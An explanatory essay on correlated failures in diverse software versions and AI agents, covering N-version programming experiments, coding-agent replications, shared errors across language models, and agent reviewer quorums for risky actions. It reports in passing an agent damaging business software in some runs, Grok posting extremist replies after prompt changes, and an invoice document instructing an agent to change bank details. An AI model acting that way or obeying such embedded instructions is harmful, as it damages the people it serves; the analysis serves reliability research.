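Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, stress that the earlier models describe the average behavior of a randomly chosen pair, whereas a buyer usually has one particular pair, which can behave very differently. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues with four possible programs and five possible inputs, a random pair fails together 0.37% of the time on average. However, two of the programs fail on exactly the same inputs, which arrive 0.85% of the time, while another two never fail together.

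This is less of a problem for copies. The firm runs the same template anew on every invoice, so its results average out over time. But the template itself is a single draw from all the templates a developer might have built, and adding copies can't average out an unlucky draw.

Bishop and colleagues made a cautious calculation for a nuclear protection system with two channels, one with software and one with only hardware. They could estimate how often the hardware channel failed on each type of demand, but they had only an average failure rate for the software. They therefore assumed the worst case, that all the software's failures occurred on the types of demand the hardware channel handled worst.

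The payment firm could do the same. Suppose 2% of its bad invoices are in foreign currency, and its second checker approves 20% of those and 2% of the rest. The agent approves 1% of all bad invoices, but nobody knows which ones. In the worst case they are all in foreign currency, and the probability that both approve a bad invoice is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. Multiplying their average approval rates would give only 0.00024. The worst-case figure still assumes that the agent and the checker fail independently within each type of invoice.

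Both models also assume that teams draw their programs without influencing each other, which Salako and Strigini call the "independent sampling assumption". This assumption can still hold if both teams learned from the same textbooks and have the same blind spots, because those blind spots raise θ for certain inputs. It fails when some uncertain event during development affects both teams, such as a correction to the specification or the choice of test cases.

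Suppose every program starts with the same fault, and half of all possible test suites reveal it. The probability that two programs both keep the fault is 0.25 if each team uses its own randomly chosen suite, and 0.5 if they share one. Popov and Littlewood found that sharing a suite makes joint failure more likely on average when both programs come from the same population. But they also point out that if running tests takes little effort, running two suites on both programs may be better than running one on each, because both programs improve. Similarly, one correction to a specification may make two programs more alike and still make the pair safer.

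Agents that read each other's answers also break the assumption, because one agent's mistake can change another's chance of failing on the same invoice. If the firm measures joint failure in isolated runs and then lets its agents discuss each invoice, the measured figure could be too low if agents adopt each other's mistakes, or too high if the discussion corrects them.

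## What experiments show about programs written separately

The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts that separately built programs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others, but it can't predict how often. To measure that, researchers need many programs written to one specification and run on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected such a set from students in the 1980s, and in 2026 a team repeated their experiment with AI coding agents. In both experiments, programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures in both, though much of the reduction came from outvoting one unusually bad program.

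### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave 27 students the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 were at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any reference books.

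Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

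Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. The worst failed on 9,656.

The test for independence needs only these failure counts. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of their individual chances of success. The chance that exactly one fails is calculated similarly, and subtracting both from one gives the chance that two or more fail. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives a prediction of about 127 such coincident failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is 100 standard deviations above the prediction, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs failed on 704 of these inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

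Programs written on opposite sides of the country failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs, so if their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, but a shared fault did not always produce shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

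In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code and also found that apparently unrelated mistakes sometimes caused failures on the same inputs. They attribute this to special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. An engineer who only reads the code of two programs could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the programs will fail together.

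A fault may also affect only a narrow range of inputs. Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs on which these programs had failed and ran the programs again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault, according to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues. A small change to the input can therefore protect against some faults about as well as a second program could, but it is almost useless against others.

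### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise rather than a disciplined development process. In their view, the student programmers had tested their programs too little, and the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to their own flight-control experiment at UCLA, in which they removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance and found only one pair of identical faults.

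Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed in 0.07% of tests on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed in 27%, although that comparison may be unfair because the UCLA inputs could have been chosen for difficulty. The flight-control study had reported no failure rates and had not tested for independence. Counting identical faults does not test for it, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. Later, a group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from a NASA project and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

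Knight and Leveson's position is stronger, because the critics had no failure data that supported independence. But the critics were right that a better process helps. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a later flight-control experiment with close control of the specification and much heavier acceptance testing. At the end, 11 of its 12 programs had no known faults, so any three of the 12 would have had a correct majority, whether or not their failures were independent.

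Bishop also objects to the choice of problem on technical grounds. Suppose two payment agents each refer an invoice to a person if they see any of ten warning signs, and each occasionally sees a sign that isn't there. An invoice with a real warning sign goes to a person anyway, so these mistakes affect the outcome only on clean invoices. If one invoice in ten is clean, the agents will fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if their internal mistakes are independent.

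The launch program has many "or" conditions of this kind. Bishop calculates that they could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten or a hundred, and suggests that the problem may be close to a worst case. That is a good reason not to apply the 1986 numbers to other software. But it doesn't show that separately written programs fail independently, because the NASA and flight-control programs had little scope for this effect and coincident failures still limited what voting could achieve.

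### Whether a vote still pays

Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions with a vote are more reliable than one "good" version. He also thought they were cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

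The 1986 data give him some support. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that an average program failed 698 times in a million and an average vote of three programs failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. However, the worst program was responsible for about half of the failures. Without it, the averages were 354 and 32, and the improvement fell to 11-fold.

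Hatton's argument also assumes that voting helps more as the individual programs get better. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst programs one at a time. The improvement from voting varied between 7-fold and 19-fold at first, then rose to 40-fold or more once nine or ten programs had been removed. The NASA programs showed roughly the opposite. When single programs failed 38 times in a million, a vote of three was only twice as good, but under conditions where they failed 6,387 times in a million, it was 64 times as good. Neither experiment was meant to answer this question, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether better programs will make voting more or less helpful in a given project.

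A simple calculation by Bishop shows when voting among three programs is likely to help. If each program has probability p of containing no faults, the probability that at least two of the three are fault-free is p²(3 − 2p). At p = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so three programs are no safer than one. At p = 0.9 the risk of lacking a fault-free majority is about a third of the risk that a single program is faulty, and at p = 0.99 it is about a thirtieth. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that faulty programs always fail together. It also assumes that developers could not have spent the money for the extra versions on improving a single one.

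Airbus used separately written versions of software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping teams separate would have limited communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps guard against errors in the requirements. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure that anyone had attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse versions. They considered this weak evidence because manufacturers had published little data. They argued for diversity because it protects against a single program turning out unusually bad.

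### The same specification given to coding agents

Cost was the main practical objection to N-version programming, and coding agents have largely removed that objection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch specification to five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, running a total of 23 models. Each combination of tool and model was asked for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, which made 69 attempts. Twelve attempts did not produce the required program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave wrong answers in the 200-case acceptance test. The researchers then tested the remaining 48 programs on a million random inputs.

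These programs were on the whole more reliable than the students'. Twenty-seven of the 48 never failed, compared with six of 27 in 1986. But the programs that did fail often failed on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs. The correlation between two programs' failures is defined only if each failed at least once, which was true of 210 pairs. Among these, 34 of the 52 pairs written with the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs written with different tools (55%). Using a different tool gave surprisingly little protection, and programs in different languages also often failed on exactly the same inputs. The two programs in a same-tool pair always differ in model, language or both, so they are not copies of one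 template.

Most of the trouble came from two of the 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points but is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program that used it would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

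Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for two other conditions, where the specification leaves open how to measure an angle and the two readings give different results in borderline cases. The circumcircle mistake looks more like bad geometry, because the question has only one correct answer, though a clearer specification might have prevented it.

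A single mistake could also account for 120 of the 121 perfect overlaps, because sixteen programs that failed on identical inputs would form 120 pairs.

### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for the groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

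The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's published figures to check where that gain came from. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Without it, the mean for single programs drops from 387 to about 173.

The voted results look like the effect of one shared fault. No group failed more than 419 times, and 419 is also the number of coincident failures within each of the three languages. If 18 of the 48 programs shared a fault that made them fail on the same 419 inputs, and another pair of programs both failed on ten other inputs, then 11,844 groups would have no failures and the mean would be 130.99, which exactly matches the published figures.

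If this reconstruction is right, the means divide as follows.

| Source of failures | Mean for one program | Mean for a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The shared fault | 157 | 131 |
| Everything else | 230 | less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting almost eliminated the failures that few programs shared, including those of the worst program, but it reduced failures from the shared fault by only a sixth. On the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 programs failed, so the difficulty function θ is 0.375, and the majority in a group of three is wrong 31% of the time. If only four of the 48 programs had contained the fault, the majority would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

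Leaving out the worst program cuts the benefit of voting even more sharply than it did in 1986. The improvement falls from threefold to about 1.3-fold or 1.4-fold, depending on whether that program also had the shared fault. Voting still helped a buyer who might otherwise have picked the worst program. Littlewood and colleagues had this kind of insurance in mind, but it depends on drawing the three programs separately, because three copies of the worst program would all fail on the same inputs.

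More testing might have been a better use of the effort. A program with the shared fault has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests but less than a 2% chance of passing 10,000. But the researchers had a reference program that supplied the right answers, and a firm usually would not have one.

Without a reference, a firm can still investigate disagreements instead of letting the majority decide. In the reconstruction, all three programs in a group are wrong on the 419 inputs less than 5% of the time, so most groups whose majority is wrong would still have disagreed. Bishop reports similar evidence from older experiments. When researchers on one project investigated every disagreement among three programs, they found 31 of 33 known faults. In tests on launch interceptor programs, where a fault counted as found only if the majority was right, 18 of 27 were found. The projects differed in other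 ways, but investigating disagreements can expose a fault that two programs share and that a majority vote can hide.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

The repeated launch experiment covers one specification and has only one program from each configuration. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 12 models to solve each problem five times for every combination of five languages and three kinds of prompt, which gave about 200,000 attempts.

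The researchers filtered both the problems and the programs. From 1,651 problems, they removed 824 as too hard, 342 as too easy, and others that were too short or had several valid answers. They then discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Other versions of this program filter led to the same main conclusions. But the results describe problems of middling difficulty, on which models fail fairly often, and may not apply to an agent that fails once in a thousand times.

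The models were not the strongest of their day either. They included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several small open models. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest systems, partly because of cost. The launch experiment used newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Their main measure is redundancy effectiveness, the share of the gain available under independence that a vote actually achieves:

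effectiveness = (voted reliability − average single reliability) / (reliability expected under independence − average single reliability)

Reliability here means the proportion of cases in which a program, or a group of programs, passes every test for a problem. Suppose single programs average 80% reliability, a vote reaches 84%, and a vote would have reached 90% if the programs failed independently. The vote gained 4 of the 10 points expected under independence, so its effectiveness is 0.4. The independence figure assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard for a given program. They rarely are, so the Eckhardt–Lee model predicts a value below 1, and comparing different kinds of group is more informative than the value itself.

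| What the versions have in common | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Three programs from one model achieved about a quarter of the gain they would have achieved if they had failed independently. Mixing models raised this share to 0.44, and each of the 12 models did better with partners from other models than with more of its own programs. Changing the prompt made very little difference, even though one prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning and another asked for unconventional solutions. Adding two more programs raised the share by at most 0.01 in any row.

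The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues measured the overlap between two programs' failures in standard deviations above what independence predicts. It averaged 2.0 on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Some of that increase arises because each problem had about 21 edge cases and only ten ordinary tests. With the same correlation, the larger number of tests alone would raise the score to about 3, so the true increase in overlap is probably modest. The gap between same-model and mixed pairs rose from 0.36 to 0.78, which is more than the number of tests would explain.

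Test results can also make programs look more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the same basic mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. A majority vote among such programs might correct their errors on these tests, yet the programs could still fail together on an untested input.

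Groups of three versions were more reliable on average when they came from a single model than when they mixed models, 0.92 against 0.90. Nogueira and colleagues explain that more of the strong models' programs survived the filter, so strong models supplied more of the single-model groups. But the strongest model, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 on its own, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A firm that knows which model is best for its task might therefore lose reliability by including weaker models in the vote.

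## How far language models share their mistakes: weights, prompts and evidence

The coding experiments compared finished programs, which normally give the same answer for the same input. An agent may answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so the payment firm also needs to know how often one agent would repeat its own mistake. If a second copy receives the forged invoice that the first one approved, it might approve the invoice too because of a flaw in the weights, the system prompt or the supplier register. An agent built on another company's model might recognise the forgery, but it would still receive the same prompt and consult the same register.

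### One model, run again

Running a model many times on the same tasks can show how persistent its failures are. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran several models 64 times on each question. Some questions came from GAIA, a test for general assistants that often requires web searches and several steps of reasoning. Others came from FRAMES, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents.

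They report the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between questions. When answers are either right or wrong, this share is the correlation ρ between two runs on the same question, and the effective number of copies cannot exceed 1/ρ. If a single run fails with probability p, the probability that a second run fails once the first has failed is p + ρ(1 − p).

| Model and test | One run fails | Second run fails after the first has | ρ | Limit on effective number |
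|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 (easiest) | 38% | 86% | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 (hardest) | 56% | 84% | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 93% | 95% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 23% | 61% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FRAMES | 34% | 79% | 0.69 | 1.5 |

In most rows, a second run is far more likely to fail if the first did. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where ρ is low but a second run still helps little because the model nearly always fails. A low correlation therefore helps only if the failure rate is also low.

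These models are now more than a year old, but newer ones also concentrate their failures on particular tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks repairing security flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks, had mixed results on 44 and failed every time on 68, so at least two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it never solved. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 66 tasks and never solved 52, so its share is at least half.

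Consistency varies a good deal between models. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific software, Astra's result changed between attempts on eight of 85 tasks, while Gemini's changed on 33. A more consistent agent gives more predictable results but gains less from extra copies. On *CWE-bench*, Astra had the lowest score of the four leading agents when one success in four attempts counted as solving a task.

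Five attempts by the same coding agent all fail far more often than they would if the failures were independent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent, built on the model Devstral 2, failed 36.5% of the time. If its failures had been independent, five attempts in a row would have failed on 0.6% of tasks, but they failed on 23.8%. Results still varied between runs at temperature zero, a setting that should make the software always choose the most probable next word, so a firm can't make its copies behave identically just by turning off random sampling.

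A model that fails repeatedly on the same input can also give the same wrong answer each time. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision models traced paths through images and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of one model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Random errors would rarely produce matching sequences.

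Researchers have to change the prompt to find out whether such mistakes come from the weights or from the prompt. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each question. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 consistently gave a wrong answer to everyone who tested it. Changing the wording evidently did not remove those mistakes. However, each question had only two or three testers on average, the participants may have shared prompts, and some of the consistency came from a preference for answers in certain positions on the list.

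### Failures that a second run might avoid

The evidence is more mixed for long procedures. In *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each handled 73 simulated aircraft emergencies three times, and they failed in 61% of runs. Once a model had failed a task, another of its runs on that task failed 83% of the time, as calculated from the published figures. Part of the increase from 61% to 83% is due to weak models that fail at almost everything. After allowing for differences between models, the correlation between a model's runs on the same task is still about 0.5.

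Yet many of the individual mistakes were slips. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the required steps missing from failed runs appeared in another run of the same task. An agent can therefore fail a task almost every time even if no single mistake is persistent. If a procedure has ten steps and the agent forgets each with probability 0.2, it will fail in 89% of runs, but it will often forget different steps in different runs. Comparing the runs step by step could then catch omissions that comparing final results would miss.

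Harmful actions may also be less persistent than ordinary failures. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) includes 224 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 business-software tasks. The agent caused damage on only one task, in five of that task's 32 runs. A second copy of the agent given that task would probably do no damage, but its risk of about 16% would be roughly 20 times the average across the 20 tasks. The lack of damage on the other tasks is weak evidence that they are safe, because most of the others shown had only eight runs, and eight runs without damage are compatible with a damage rate as high as 37%.

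For ordinary tasks, a correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 is a fair first guess, which would make any number of copies worth at most two independent ones. The firm shouldn't use that guess for rare, high-stakes actions without testing those actions separately.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

If copies repeat one another's mistakes, the obvious remedy is to use an agent built on another model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how different the mistakes of more than 350 models are, using their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

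On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. On the larger HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed about seven percentage points more often on HuggingFace and two points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added nearly eight points on HuggingFace. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models that shared neither, which was about 40% on HuggingFace for models of average accuracy.

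Accuracy mattered more on Helm. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement on wrong answers rose by about 13 points. A firm that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

Vendor names don't always reveal a connection between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

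These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the rate of joint failure. Suppose two weak models both err on 30% of questions and choose the same wrong option on half of those. They share a wrong answer on 15% of all questions. If two stronger models both err on 10% and agree on three-quarters of those, they share a wrong answer on only 7.5%. The stronger pair is safer to rely on, even though its mistakes are more similar. The measure is also of little use for the payment agents, which either approve an invoice or refer it, because two agents that are both wrong about a forged invoice must both have approved it.

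*CWE-bench* shows more directly how often two models fail the same tasks. Opus 5.5 solved 33 of the 68 tasks that Astra failed in all four attempts, so using a second model helped. But neither model ever solved the other 35, compared with about 14 expected if their failures were independent.

### Hard questions or related models

The main objection to such comparisons is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. A misleading detail in a question could lead two models to the same wrong answer even if they had no training data in common. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this kind of shared failure between independently developed systems.

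In the August working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) tries to separate failures that models share because the questions are hard from those they share because the models are related. The first part uses past results from 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.498, where zero is the agreement expected by chance given each model's failure rate.

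Zinner then adjusted for difficulty with an item-response model, a method that test designers use to compare exam questions. In its usual form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

where s is the model's skill, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose skill is a unit higher has a 73% chance. The method estimates these values from all the answers, then checks whether two models still fail together more often than the values predict.

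After this adjustment, the median correlation was −0.018, so a typical pair of models failed together no more often than expected from question difficulty and the models' skill. This figure is not directly comparable with 0.498, because the two measure different things. Both cover only the 4% of possible pairs that had enough questions in common.

In a second test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, Zinner estimates a small remaining dependence of 0.068 between model families. In both tests, the groups of models that tended to fail together hardly matched the companies that built them. Kim and colleagues also found only small effects of company, so the number of vendors is a poor measure of how diverse a group of agents is.

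The adjustment can't detect a flaw that every model shares, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same false claim from a popular website, they would all fail questions about it, and the method would record those questions as hard. So even when the method shows that a particular pair is no more alike than the rest, all the models may still share a flaw.

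The aircraft experiment offers some evidence of such blind spots. Yuan and colleagues read the reasons that four models gave for departing from an aircraft's handbook. In four of the 12 types of emergency, at least three models gave the same kind of reason, which was plausible in general but wrong for that aircraft. The researchers compared the 20 tasks involving these four types with 20 others on which the four weakest models had done about as badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, succeeded in 80% of its runs on the comparison tasks but only 40% on those with the shared misconception. Better models had improved far less on the misconception tasks than on the comparison tasks.

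Even a perfect adjustment would not make joint failure rarer. Suppose two agents from unrelated companies each fail independently half the time on the same difficult 2% of invoices, as the copies did in an earlier example. After the adjustment, their failures would show no correlation, but they would still fail together on 0.5% of all invoices, and the losses would be the same as if the agents were related.

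Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had picked its interviewees at random. Some of those rejections were presumably correct, since the models all read the same résumés. But if all 20 firms wrongly reject an applicant, the harm to that applicant is the same even if the models erred only because the résumé was hard to judge.

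The right remedy for the firm depends on why the two agents fail together. If they were built from the same base model, replacing one may help. If the forgeries are hard for every model on the market, the firm needs a different kind of check, such as a phone call to the supplier.

### When a less similar model changes little

Even if a different model lowers the correlation, the rate of joint failure may barely fall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a paper from November, separate the two quantities. If two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation ρ, then

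P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected from independent models, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two models each fail 20% of the time and ρ = 0.36, they fail together 0.04 + 0.0576, or about 9.8%, of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both failure rates to 15% while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

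Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models from five families to judge whether fixed claims were true. They also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of truth or falsehood in a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered much more than whether they came from different families.

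These results depend on fairly high error rates. If each agent fails on only 1% of bad invoices, independent agents would both fail on 0.01%, so almost all joint failures come from the correlation. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut joint failures from 0.37% to 0.27%, a reduction of more than a quarter. Using a different model family for the second agent may therefore help the payment firm more than this experiment suggests, provided that the second agent is about as accurate as the first and ρ falls by a similar amount for rare mistakes.

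The firm will rarely know the right answers, which makes shared errors hard to count. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, the firm can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. The method gives only a minimum count, because it misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A model trained to be consistent would make mostly errors of that kind.

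### One prompt, many conversations

Changing the prompt did little to make generated programs fail independently. But a bad prompt can make copies of a model fail together, as happened twice in 2025 with xAI's chatbot Grok.

In May, the Grok bot on X began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed the company's review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

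On 8 July, xAI's bot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI said the cause was a software update that had added outdated instructions to the prompt. These instructions were not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post the bot was answering. They were active for 16 hours, during which the bot was liable to echo extremist posts. xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

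In the terms used for the payment agent, the outdated instructions were the fault and the extremist posts were the trigger. A conversation about the weather had the same fault, but the user might have noticed nothing. xAI said that the language model itself was not the cause, and that the company had found the harmful lines by experimenting with the instructions. That makes the explanation more credible than a guess based on timing alone, although both claims come from xAI. The weights still played some part, since another model might have followed the same instructions less closely.

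Small changes in wording can also matter. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on assistant and customer-service tasks with five rewordings of each instruction. Sensitivity to wording varied substantially between models, though most coped well with simulated technical faults such as an unresponsive tool. A seemingly harmless edit to a shared system prompt could therefore affect every copy of an agent, and one trial conversation might not reveal the effect.

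A shared prompt can also make different models fail together. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failure rose 4.3-fold (interval 3.4 to 5.9). At the payment firm, a similar conflict might arise if the system prompt forbade changes to bank details while a document in the invoice ordered the agent to make one.

The increase could occur even if the models did not become more alike. If two agents fail independently and a conflict doubles each one's failure rate, their joint failures quadruple. Zinner also tested milder disturbances to the instructions, and those results were compatible with no effect. The experiment shows that a severe conflict can make different models fail together, but it did not measure how often real agents encounter one.

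### One corrupted source, many reviewers

Different models with different prompts can still read the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, September 2026) examines groups of agents that must approve a risky action, such as deleting part of a database. He and Yu count the smallest number of separate faults that could mislead enough reviewers to authorise the action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and one out-of-date data feed reaches three of them, that number is one. Adding reviewers can't raise it if three approvals are still enough.

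He and Yu simulated groups of three reviewers and introduced a fault into the evidence. The table shows the share of unsafe actions each group approved.

| Reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one shared source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, one shared source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, three separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

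This simulation used no language models. He and Yu programmed each reviewer to fail with a set, high probability if the fault reached it, and the label "different model" gave almost no protection. The very large advantage of separate sources therefore follows from their assumptions. The simulation also leaves out flaws in the model itself, which could mislead all three reviewers in the third row. The disagreement rate may still be useful in practice. With separate sources, reviewers disagreed in about 91% of cases instead of 26%, which made the fault much easier to notice.

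To test real models, He and Yu have designed 120 tasks, 80 with an unsafe proposed action and 40 with a safe one. Each task has three sources of evidence, and any accurate source is enough to reach the right decision. When the proposed action is unsafe, the first source is false. In one task, a monitoring service reports that nobody is using a copy of a database, while network records and the database's own status show that it is in use. Researchers would run the four arrangements in the table five times on each task. He and Yu have fixed the tasks and the procedure but have not yet reported results from any language model.

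Two experiments by Zinner suggest that the advantage of separate sources may be smaller with real models. In the first study, Zinner predicted that varying the sources of evidence would make failures less correlated than replacing one model service with another would. In both tests, replacing the service did more. The replacement changed several things, including the model and how the provider ran it, so the result does not isolate the model's effect. But it does count against assuming that separate evidence is always the better choice.

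The follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026), tested shared corruption directly. Eight model services received records with deliberate errors in tasks such as arithmetic and data extraction. Each had to flag the error, identify it and supply the correct value in a prescribed form. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version. In the other, each received a version drawn separately from the same pool, so some services could still get the same one.

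| Outcome over 1,677 tasks | Separately drawn errors | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of services that failed | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| All eight failed | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| At least four of the eight failed | 69.7% | 69.0% |

The average rose only slightly, which is compatible with no effect, but the number of tasks on which all eight failed rose from 77 to 117.

Shared corruption accounts for only part of the overlap. With an average failure rate of 59.2%, all eight services would have failed together on at most 1.5% of tasks if their failures were independent. With separately drawn errors, all eight failed together on 4.6% of tasks, probably because some tasks were harder than others. Giving all eight the same error raised that rate by 2.4 percentage points (interval 1.0 to 3.8).

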